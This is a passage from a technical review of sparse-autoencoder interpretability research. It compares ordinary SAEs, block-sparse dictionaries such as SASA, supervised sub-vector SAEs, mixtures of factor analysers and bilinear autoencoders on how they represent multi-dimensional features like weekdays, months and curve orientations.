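Neither of the two obvious explanations is enough by itself:

- **Absorption.** A latent for "yellow shovel" might replace the one for "shovel". But Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, lost latents at similar rates to other types.
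- **Interference.** Adding an adjective might disturb latents that overlap with its direction. Bolik and colleagues added random mixtures of decoder directions to the noun's activation vector and sometimes saw losses of a similar size. These losses did not increase with depth as they do for real adjectives, and the added vectors were as long as the original activation vector, which is a large disturbance.

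Sets of active latents did not match human concepts especially well either. Bolik and colleagues grouped words by the overlap between their active latents and compared the groups with human categories such as birds. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, groups from the best layer of Gemma 3 270M scored 0.42, compared with 0.47 for groups based on the model's full activation vectors. Neither method reliably reproduced human judgements of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The overlap measure ignores how strongly each latent fires, so these results are stronger evidence against lists of active latents than against the subspaces those latents span.

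### Countries and relations

If two groups of latents represent separate parts, it should be possible to exchange one and keep the other. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B with questions about the capital, currency and language of ten countries. For each prompt, they built groups of latents in three steps:

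1. At every layer, keep the latents that are among the five most active on any token.
2. Link two latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Remove latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary tokens, and treat each set of latents that remain connected as a component.

Co-firing is weak evidence here because the prompts are short. Two latents that fire only on the token "China" have a correlation of 1, whatever they represent. Switching components off gives stronger evidence. In most cases, only two or three components had a large effect on the output.

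Gemma originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% as the capital of China. Without the China component, its top answers were still capitals, but of other countries, led by Madrid at 39% and Warsaw at 10%. Without the capital component, it gave 12% to "the", 6.7% to "China" and 6.4% to "Beijing", so the topic of China remained.

Deng and colleagues then switched off a component from the prompt and amplified one for a different country or relation. They counted it as a success when the model gave the answer to the altered question. They ran the same test on translations of 11 English words and on transformations of eight verbs, such as the past tense.

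| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, one latent per component | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

In one example, the prompt was about China's currency, and the researchers switched the components to Nigeria and language. The model then gave "English" a probability of 96%. If changes of country and relation succeeded independently, both would succeed about 0.96 × 0.93 = 89% of the time, close to the observed 90%. The two components therefore behave like separate parts for country facts.

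The verb results were much weaker. When the researchers amplified the component for "sink" in past-tense questions, the model produced "sought" and "slid", which suggests that the component may represent words starting with "s". Deng and colleagues think that general relations such as the past tense may depend more on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.

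Removing components for country facts left accuracy at 100% on other country facts and on verbs, and at 93% on translation. Removing verb components reduced accuracy to 63–73% on all three tasks, so these components were less specific.

Whole components did better than single latents, but the comparison is uneven because a component can contain latents from many layers, while a single latent acts at only one. One latent per layer, or a random group of the same size, would be a fairer baseline. The researchers also selected the components by hand, partly by their effect on the output. Automatic labels would not have been enough to find them, since none of the latents in the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

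The latents in each of these components belong to different layers, so they do not form a cluster with a single span. Eight of the ten country components begin in the first layer, while relation components are concentrated in the last quarter to half of the network. Amplification raises each latent in proportion to its own recorded maximum, so the experiments do not vary the relative strengths of latents within a component. The results support treating a country and a relation as separate units of several latents each, but they do not show that the ratios between those latents matter.

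### Giving each concept its own sub-vector

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders as unconstrained feature models for semantic composition*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) named the parts in advance instead of searching for them. The parts were concepts such as blond hair, blue eyes, sitting and holding a gun. They tried to reconstruct prompt embeddings, the vectors that the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 computes from the user's text.

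Each concept has its own sub-vector of ten numbers. The numbers are zero when the prompt does not contain the concept, and otherwise have the same learned values in every prompt. Training adjusts these values and a linear decoder to reconstruct about 1,500 prompt embeddings. The method uses no encoder or L1 penalty because the labels determine which sub-vectors are active.

El Harzli and colleagues edit an image by setting one concept's sub-vector to zero, inserting another's, or both. They could produce combinations that never occurred in training, such as a blond character with blue eyes in a setting where all such characters had been dark-haired. They inspected more than 50 images with altered hair colour and found the correct colour in every one. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the image. The method also cannot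 discover unlabelled concepts, whereas an ordinary SAE can.

Each concept's sub-vector of ten numbers is fixed and the decoder is linear, so the concept adds the same vector to every reconstruction in which it appears. One latent per concept, with a fixed activation and a suitable decoder direction, could produce identical reconstructions. The successful edits are therefore evidence that single directions can combine, but they don't show that each concept needs a subspace. El Harzli and colleagues also describe, but did not train, a version with an encoder that could let the ten numbers vary from prompt to prompt. A sub-vector for blond hair could then also represent its shade.

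## Dictionaries built from subspaces

A dictionary can also learn its subspaces without the labels that the method of El Harzli and colleagues uses. Its basic unit is then a block, a group of directions that the encoder switches on and off together. If a feature such as the weekday occupies a small subspace, one block could hold all of it, so researchers would not need to reassemble it from separate latents.

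Statisticians call this kind of constraint block sparsity or group sparsity, and it is older than SAEs. In 2026, Dalili and Mahdavi used it to build the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) for language models, and Fel and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, used it to build three "block-sparse featurizers", which they tested on vision models.

### How a block fires

Both designs process an activation vector in four steps:

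1. The encoder multiplies the vector by a separate matrix for each block, which gives each block a short list of numbers, its code. There is no ReLU, so the numbers can be negative.
2. It measures the length of each code, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers.
3. It keeps a fixed number of blocks with the longest codes and sets the rest to zero.
4. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its direction and adds up the results.

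(One of the three featurizers replaces the fixed number in step 3 with a learned threshold on length.) Suppose that each block has two directions and that only two blocks may be active:

| Block | Code | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3.16 |
| B | (2, −2.5) | 3.20 |
| C | (0.5, 2.9) | 2.94 |

The encoder keeps A and B but drops C, even though C contains 2.9, the second-largest number in the table. A rule that kept the four individual numbers with the largest absolute values would keep 3, 2.9, −2.5 and 2, and so would use parts of all three blocks.

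Once a block is active, its numbers can take any values without an extra penalty. This removes the advantage that an L1 penalty gives to diagonal latents. The codes (3, 3) and (4.24, 0) have the same length, so adding a direction that points at (3, 3) doesn't reduce the penalty. Because its numbers can be negative, a block can also represent any point in its span, whereas the latents of an ordinary SAE can represent only points in a cone.

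### Why a block's axes are arbitrary

A block's directions are only one of many sets of axes for its subspace. Take block A, suppose its directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and turn both by 45 degrees:

| | Original axes | Turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Code | (3, 1) | (2.83, −1.41) |
| Contribution | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Length of the code | 3.16 | 3.16 |
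| Sum of absolute values | 4 | 4.24 |

The reconstruction depends on the contribution, and the choice of active blocks depends on the length. Neither the contribution nor the length changes with the choice of axes, so training does not favor one set of axes over another. An L1 penalty would favor the original axes here because it penalizes the sum in the last row.

The individual numbers in a block's code therefore have no fixed meaning. In an ordinary SAE, one latent may represent the 1980s and another years ending in 7, and a researcher can label each. A block's span could include both features, but its axes might mix decade and final digit in any proportion.

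Fel and colleagues deal with this by running PCA on a block's contributions across many inputs. The length of the code then gives the strength of the concept, and the PCA coordinates give the position within the concept. PCA makes the axes reproducible, but it orders them by variance, and the direction of greatest variance may not correspond to the decade. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that a learned subspace lacks interpretable coordinates and that they often had to inspect blocks by hand.

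### Keeping a feature in one block

A block dictionary could still split a feature, for example by using one block for the first half of the week and another for the second. SASA discourages this with a second term in its loss. Each block's encoder and decoder matrices multiply to give a single map from activations to the block's contributions, and SASA penalises this map's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Only directions that the block reproduces add to this sum, and they add more the more fully the block reproduces them.

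Splitting a feature between blocks makes the penalty count the same directions more than once. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, with a penalty weight of 0.1, the best single block has a loss of 0.19. If two blocks each cover two opposite quarters of the circle, both need two directions, and their combined loss is at least 0.33.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove the general version. They assume that a feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, only one block may fire, blocks are wide enough and the penalty is not too strong. At the lowest possible loss, the same block then encodes practically every value and recovers the feature's subspace. The theorem covers a single feature on its own, so it does not show that a trained encoder will pick the right blocks when several features overlap.

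The synthetic data described earlier, with four features in every input, test that harder case. The TopK SAE with 32 active latents split each 16-dimensional feature across hundreds of latents and explained 47% of its variance. SASA, with four active blocks of width eight, used 2.1 blocks per feature on average and explained 83%. But SASA explained only 92% of the variance of one-dimensional features, while the TopK SAE explained more than 99%. The test also favors SASA, because the number of active blocks exactly matched the number of features in each input.

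They switched off the nuclear-norm penalty for that comparison and tested it separately with blocks of width ten. For one-dimensional features, the penalty reduced the average number of dimensions in use from 7.1 to 4.2, a clear improvement but still far above 1. For eight-dimensional features, the number barely changed.

### One block against several latents in GPT-2

For the main test, Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. SASA had 4,096 blocks of width six, 20 of which were active on each token, for a total of 24,576 directions and 120 active numbers. They also trained three kinds of ordinary SAE with the same totals on the same amount of text.

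| | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Absorption, first letters | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| Absorption, concept families | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Explanation score | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The reconstruction score measures how well GPT-2 predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. Unchanged predictions score 100%, and replacing the activations with zeros scores 0%. SASA falls 1.3 points short of 100%, about four times BatchTopK's shortfall, though its score is close to the others.

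SASA has less absorption in both tests. The second test covers ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries, colours and animals, and measures how much other units must contribute when a family's main units don't fully represent it. This test treats a whole block as one unit, so it does not count absorption between directions inside a block. That is reasonable if the block is the unit of analysis, but it helps SASA. The first-letter test scores each direction separately, and SASA's lead there depends on the settings. With 60 active numbers instead of 120, BatchTopK had less absorption (9.1%, against 10.7% for SASA).

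SASA does worst on the explanation score, which measures how well automatic labels predict where a unit fires. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that it may be hard to cover several related values in one description, which is a drawback for anyone who relies on automatic labels.

The result most relevant to clusters is how accurately each method's features identify which member of a family is present, such as which weekday. For each family, a linear classifier was trained on either the SASA block that best detects the family or up to six of the best-detecting SAE latents. The classifier identified the member 86.2% of the time with SASA and 68.9% of the time with BatchTopK, the best ordinary SAE.

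The rule for choosing latents partly explains this gap. A unit was eligible only if it fired on at least half of the family's examples. This would normally exclude a latent that fires only on "Monday", because Monday makes up much less than half of the weekday examples. Yet six latents that each fire on a different day could identify all seven days, since the seventh is the day on which none of them fires. The test therefore shows that a block which detects a family also tends to identify the member, and that latents which detect a family identify the member less well. It does not show that six SAE latents cannot identify the member. With a budget of 24 numbers instead of six, the gap narrowed to 94.8% against 86.7%.

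### Comparing at equal reconstruction

The comparison above fixes the number of active directions, and SASA then reconstructs worse. Dalili and Mahdavi also trained smaller dictionaries, with 12,288 directions, at several levels of sparsity. Their results make it possible to pair each SASA model with an ordinary SAE that reconstructs about equally well:

| | Active numbers | Reconstruction score | Family absorption | Member identified (up to six numbers) |
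|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 30 | 98.7% | 26.5% | 52.7% |
| SASA | 120 (20 blocks) | 98.5% | 25.5% | 78.2% |
| TopK | 60 | 99.2% | 43.4% | 66.1% |
| SASA | 240 (40 blocks) | 99.3% | 36.6% | 68.0% |

In the first pair, SASA has no advantage in absorption but a large one in identifying members. In the second pair, both advantages are small, and the absorption difference is within the variation between training runs. SASA's benefits in GPT-2 therefore depend partly on accepting worse reconstruction.

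In these pairs, SASA also needs about four times as many active numbers as an ordinary SAE to reconstruct equally well, though it uses fewer active units. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much each active number and each active unit should count against a dictionary. Fel and colleagues address this question with a single measure.

### What the blocks contain

One GPT-2 block responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different parts of its six-dimensional space. The block is not one feature by the definition of Engels and colleagues. A word rarely names both a day and a month, so if days and months lie in different directions, the block is a mixture of simpler features. Researchers may therefore have to split blocks, just as they may have to group latents.

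In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found that eight blocks responded selectively to month names, compared with 77 latents in a published SAE. Two of the eight accounted for 67% of the blocks' activity on those names. Inside the main block, the averages for the 12 months formed a ring in calendar order.

Averages can form a neat ring even if the values between them mean nothing. *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026) tested whether the weekday ring has meaningful intermediate states by examining the effects of perturbations and which parts of the ring activations occupy. It found little evidence that the arcs between the days represent such states, and concludes that the weekdays are better described as seven separate spokes. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that Mistral's representation of "very early on Monday" lies towards Sunday. If the newer result is right, a weekday block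 can represent intermediate values that the model hardly uses, and seven ordinary latents would describe the same plane well.

The steering experiments described earlier, which either removed a block's subspace or added a vector from it, used Mistral blocks of width eight. Dalili and Mahdavi also added each vector to prompts written for the other concept, after replacing the original month or weekday with an unrelated noun:

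| Prompts written for | Vector added | Any month name | Any weekday name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | none | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Months | month | 78.7% | 0.4% |
| Months | weekday | 7.2% | 43.4% |
| Weekdays | none | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Weekdays | month | 56.8% | 8.7% |
| Weekdays | weekday | 0.5% | 80.1% |

So each vector has its own effect, even in sentences that call for the other kind of word. Size alone cannot explain the effects, because random vectors of the same length left the relevant probability at 5.9% for both concepts. Subtracting a random vector as long as the part the researchers had removed changed the probabilities by less than half a percentage point.

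But the added vector is the block's average contribution over all the months or weekdays, which is a single fixed direction that an ordinary latent could also supply. Only the removal experiment uses the whole subspace, and it doesn't compare this with removing just the average direction. The steering results are good evidence that the blocks found something specific and causally important, but weaker evidence that it needs eight dimensions.

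### Counting bits

Fel and colleagues compare dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation vector to a chosen accuracy. A dictionary with a shorter total gives a more compact account of the activations. For a dictionary of G blocks with k active, the total is

L(x) = log₂ C(G, k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D)/N

where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of G. The first term therefore covers which blocks are active. L(z) covers the numbers in their codes, L(r) covers whatever the reconstruction missed, and L(D)/N covers the dictionary itself, shared across N tokens.

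Blocks save most on the first term. Choosing 20 of SASA's 4,096 blocks takes about 179 bits, while choosing 120 of 24,576 separate latents takes about 1,089. But a saving this large depends on an ordinary SAE needing 120 active latents, and the Matryoshka SAE above matched SASA's reconstruction with 30. Choosing 30 of 12,288 latents takes about 300 bits, compared with 159 for 20 of the 2,048 blocks in that version of SASA. The block code saves 141 bits on the choice but has 90 more numbers to transmit, so it is longer if each extra number takes more than about 1.6 bits. This rough calculation ignores the other terms, but it suggests that blocks do not automatically give a shorter code in language models.

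Fel and colleagues measured all the terms for DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without labels. To choose a sensible accuracy, they degraded its activations and checked how well simple classifiers still worked. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely fell until the activations had lost 20% of their variance, but depth estimation required keeping about 90% of it.

At the 20% level, the featurizer version with perpendicular directions in each block always gave a shorter description with blocks than with single directions, and the best width was two to four directions. For a second version, with a free encoder and decoder, the best width was one to three. The minima in description length were shallow, and Fel and colleagues trust the general direction of the result more than any exact width. The one-direction form of each featurizer allows negative activations, so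 their results don't directly compare blocks with a standard SAE.

### How many dimensions a concept uses

The best width for a whole dictionary may differ from the number of dimensions a typical concept uses. To estimate that number, Fel and colleagues gave each block up to 16 directions and measured how evenly its codes varied along them. Their main measure, stable rank, is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 16 if it is spread evenly over all 16. The average stable rank levelled off near three.

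The figure of about three depends on the measure. Stable rank is low whenever one direction dominates, even if many weaker directions carry information. Effective rank, which the same study also reports, gives the weaker directions more weight. For two of the three featurizers, it was about 60% to 66% of the block width when blocks had 16 directions, or around ten dimensions. So "about three" fairly describes where most of the variation lies, but not everything that a block encodes.

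The curve detectors in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, show why the weaker directions can matter. Researchers already knew that individual neurons in this network respond to curves at particular orientations. Ordinary SAE latents fill some of the gaps between those orientations, but each covers only a narrow range of angles. Fel and colleagues found a single block of 16 directions that stays active at every orientation.

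They then showed the network synthetic curves turned through 360 degrees and split the block's response into periodic parts:

| Turns in the block for one full turn of the curve | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 12% |

The first part is the expected circle. The second is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which may explain why some curve neurons respond at two opposite orientations. To check whether the block itself had produced the extra parts, they fed it a pure circle plus matching random noise. The second and third parts then each held only 0.04% of the variance.

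Each periodic part needs a plane, so the three parts take six dimensions, even though a single angle determines all of them. A block of three directions is therefore too small to represent them all. This is also the clearest example of a block making visible a pattern that could not be seen in separate latents, because the response at one orientation is not enough to show that a pattern repeats around the circle.

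Another pair of blocks, in DINOv3, tracked sunlight and shadow across 12 computer-generated objects. As a virtual sun moved, the length of the sunlight block's code closely followed the true brightness. The length is one number, so a single direction could also have produced this part of the result.

All of these results on real networks come from vision models. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would fit language poorly if applied directly, because language representations may have hierarchical or temporal structure that a flat set of blocks does not capture. SASA applies it directly to GPT-2, and its weaker reconstruction there is consistent with their suspicion. The weaker reconstruction could also have simpler causes, such as using a fixed width of six for features that differ in size.

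### What other methods assume

Blocks are one way to build a dictionary from units larger than a direction, and other methods make different assumptions about how activations arise.

| Method | Unit | Units combined in one activation | Freedom inside a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | A direction | Several, added together | Strength only |
| SASA and block-sparse featurizers | A subspace through the origin | Several, added together | Any point |
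| SMixAE | A small subspace behind a nonlinear encoder | Several, added together | Points that the encoder can produce |
| Mixture of factor analysers | A region with its own centre | One | Normally distributed around the centre |
| Bilinear autoencoder | A product of two linear readings | Many, with no sharp cut-off | Curved shapes, when units are combined |

SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026 for language models, is close to a block dictionary. It has many "experts", each of which compresses its input to a few numbers, and the strongest experts contribute to the reconstruction. Before compression, however, the input passes through a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values. SMixAE also selects experts over a whole batch of inputs rather than separately for each input.

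A mixture of factor analysers starts from a different assumption. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to divide a language model's activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions along which activations vary. If region c produced the activation, then

x = μ + Wz + ε

where μ is the region's centre, the columns of W are its directions, z gives the position along them and ε is noise. All of μ, W and the noise level belong to region c. The regions need not include the origin, which suits features whose values cluster around a typical point.

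The assumption fails when an activation is the sum of several features. If one feature contributes (3, 0) and another contributes (0, 3), the activation is (3, 3). When several regions could have produced an activation, the mixture averages them with weights that sum to one. Averaging these two points can give (1.5, 1.5) but never (3, 3). The weights resemble the barycentric coordinates in the Gemma search, but they measure how likely each region is to have produced the activation, and they are not evidence that the language model is uncertain.

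Fel and colleagues compared these methods on synthetic data in which, as Bhalla and colleagues assume, each activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds. The data had 128 features, half straight lines and half curved shapes, with four present in each input. They scored each method by the share of a feature's variance that one unit recovers. For the ordinary SAE, they allowed as many latents as the feature has dimensions.

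| Method | Variance recovered | After their changes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, given the true subspaces | 99% | |
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 93–97% | |
| SMixAE | 71% | 85% |
| Ordinary TopK SAE | 53% | |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 38% | 88% |

The changes support the explanation of the failures. The change to SMixAE removed the leaky ReLU and selected units separately for each input. The change to the mixture kept its learned subspaces but added several together instead of averaging them. The mixture had therefore learned useful subspaces but combined them wrongly. To handle these data without adding subspaces, it would need a region for every set of four features, or about 10.7 million regions.

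This benchmark favours block sparsity by design, because its data are the kind of sums that a block dictionary assumes. The team also used the known answers to choose the best settings for each method. Data made of separate regions would probably favour the mixture, and the benchmark cannot show which kind of data a language model resembles. It shows only that blocks beat grouping latents after training when the assumption holds. On a similar set of 128 features, the best grouping method that Jerpelea and Ananthram tried recovered 65%.

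### Reading subspaces from quadratic latents

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replace the latent's linear reading of the activation with a product of two:

f(x) = (l · x)(r · x)

The vectors l and r are learned. A single latent of this kind behaves somewhat like an ordinary one, but sums of such latents can describe curved shapes. For instance, if one latent computes the square of the first coordinate and another the square of the second, their sum is the squared distance from the origin in the plane of those two coordinates, which is constant on any circle centered at the origin.

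The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of coordinates in x, not x itself. To find related latents, Dooms and Gauderis pass the latent activations through a narrower layer, so that latents that work together share directions in that layer. For each candidate cluster, they combine the ten most strongly linked latents into one quadratic formula and calculate the three dimensions of activation space that matter most to it. They do all of this from the trained weights alone and need text only to plot activations in the three-dimensional space.

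In Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, one such space held an off-centre circle for the first digits of years, and another held a triangle for different senses or shades of "new". The researchers looked at about 50 candidates and published the most interesting ones. Roughly half showed some curved structure, although most concepts looked mainly linear. The researchers did not test whether the model uses any of these shapes.

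The main attraction of bilinear autoencoders is their consistency. Two that differed only in their random initialization computed almost the same overall map, with a similarity above 99%, whereas ordinary SAEs often divide the same feature among different latents. This similarity applies to the entire reconstruction, not to each cluster. The quadratic form also discards information, because x and −x give every latent the same activation. The latents can show that a circle is present, but finding the position on it requires the original activation vector, which the final plots use.

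### Making single latents more atomic

Levinson's *MetaSAEs* takes the opposite approach, keeping one direction per latent and penalizing latents whose directions are easy to reconstruct from other directions. The aim is a dictionary of latents that do not break down into simpler ones, so that each can have its own label. In the case described earlier, separate latents for food and web cookies replaced one that had covered both.

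This remedy suits clusters that arise because latents have mixed several features. If one latent covers "red triangle" and others cover "red" and "triangle", the first is redundant, and grouping all three into a block would keep that redundancy. Single latents also allow each axis to have its own meaning, which a block does not.

The penalty discourages tiling when a feature fills a plane. If 12 latents are spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle, each direction equals 0.58 times the sum of its two neighbours, so every latent is easy to reconstruct from others. A strong enough penalty should make the SAE use fewer directions in that plane. The remaining latents would then have to fire together, and their relative strengths would encode the position.

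But directions that are easy to reconstruct can still be correct. If the weekdays are seven separate spokes in one plane, as *Spokes, not a Ring* concludes, each spoke is about 0.8 times the sum of its neighbours. The penalty would treat all seven as redundant, although one latent per day would be the clearest description. A block would preserve the plane but would not represent the spokes as separate units. Neither remedy can detect from the directions alone whether the space between them is used.
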